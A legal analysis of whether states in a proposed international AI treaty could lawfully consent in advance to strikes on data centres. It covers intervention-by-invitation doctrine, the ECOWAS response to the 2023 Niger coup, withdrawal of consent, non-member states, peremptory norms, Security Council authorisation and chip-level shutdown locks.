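When a government invites foreign troops in, their presence does not breach the ban on force. *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* (2023) holds that valid consent takes an operation outside Article 2(4) altogether, so no exception is needed, and it judges treaties such as the African Union's on that basis. An Opinio Juris post, *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU’s Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018), reasons the same way. States consented to Article 4(h) when they ratified the Constitutive Act, just as they accepted the Security Council's powers when they joined the UN. An intervention under the article would therefore be no precedent for attacking a state that had not consented.

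Members of an AI treaty could use consent in this way, each agreeing that the others may disable any data centre on its territory that breaks the limits. In Article XII, members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. This comes close to consent, but an express statement would be safer. The promise also covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, so a state that thought the evidence was poor could still call the strike an armed attack and fight back.

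Lawyers disagree about whether a state that has consented to intervention by treaty can later withdraw that consent. The question became urgent in July 2023, when soldiers overthrew the president of Niger and the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to intervene. Niger had accepted a 1999 protocol that allows ECOWAS to act when someone overthrows an elected government, but its new rulers objected. The lawyer Erika de Wet argues that custom lets a state withdraw its consent at any time, so an intervening force needs fresh consent when it acts. The lawyer Olivier Corten reaches a similar result on the ground that the ban on force is peremptory, which means that states cannot override it by treaty.

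*Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* disagrees with both. States must keep their treaties until they leave them by the agreed procedure, even if their government changes. Requiring fresh consent would also defeat the purpose, since soldiers who have just seized power will not invite anyone to remove them. The article takes the minority view that the ban on force is not peremptory. Its better answer to Corten is that even a peremptory ban does not apply to an operation the state has agreed to.

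The argument from purpose fits AI well, because a government that was secretly building superintelligence would never consent to a strike at that moment. But the article relies heavily on ECOWAS being an organisation whose members have agreed to let one of its institutions decide by a two-thirds majority. Under Article XII, a member would instead be accepting the judgment of whichever state chose to attack it. Courts and governments would have more reason to uphold consent to a collective decision.

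Withdrawal causes a further problem, because under the draft treaty a state remains open to Protective Actions after it has left. Even on the stricter view, its consent ends when it leaves, and De Wet would let it revoke that consent sooner. A state may leave after 12 months' notice, during which it must surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, but the Security Council imposed those, and its decisions bind UN members whatever other treaties they have left.

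### Countries that never agreed

A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and under Article 103 the Charter would prevail over the treaty anyway. If the United States and China agreed to bomb a data centre in a third country, both would still be bound by Article 2(4) towards that country. They could not rely on Article 53 either, because a worldwide AI coalition is hardly a regional body, and even a regional body needs the Security Council's authorisation to use force.

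Such a clause might endanger the whole treaty, because states cannot save an agreement that conflicts with a peremptory norm by removing only the offending part. If the ban on force is peremptory and Article XII permits strikes that breach it, a state that wanted to escape the limits on training could argue that they had never bound it. The drafters could avoid this by allowing force only against members that have consented, or where the Charter already permits it.

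The members would then have to ask the Security Council for authority to act against outsiders. Their chances would be better than they look today, because a treaty led by the United States and China would bring together the two permanent members with the most advanced AI industries. Both could promise in the treaty not to veto action against a clear violation. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would also have to refrain from vetoing it. The Council could then authorise action against a site in North Korea, Yudkowsky's example, but not against one in Russia if Russia stayed out of the treaty.

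Some alternatives that Scher and colleagues mention would reduce the need for force. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either side shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could also build in locks that stop chips from working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A country that bought such chips would accept the lock as a condition of sale, even if it never joined the treaty. Switching off the chips under those terms would be very unlikely to count as force, though the method would not work on older chips or on chips that a country made itself.
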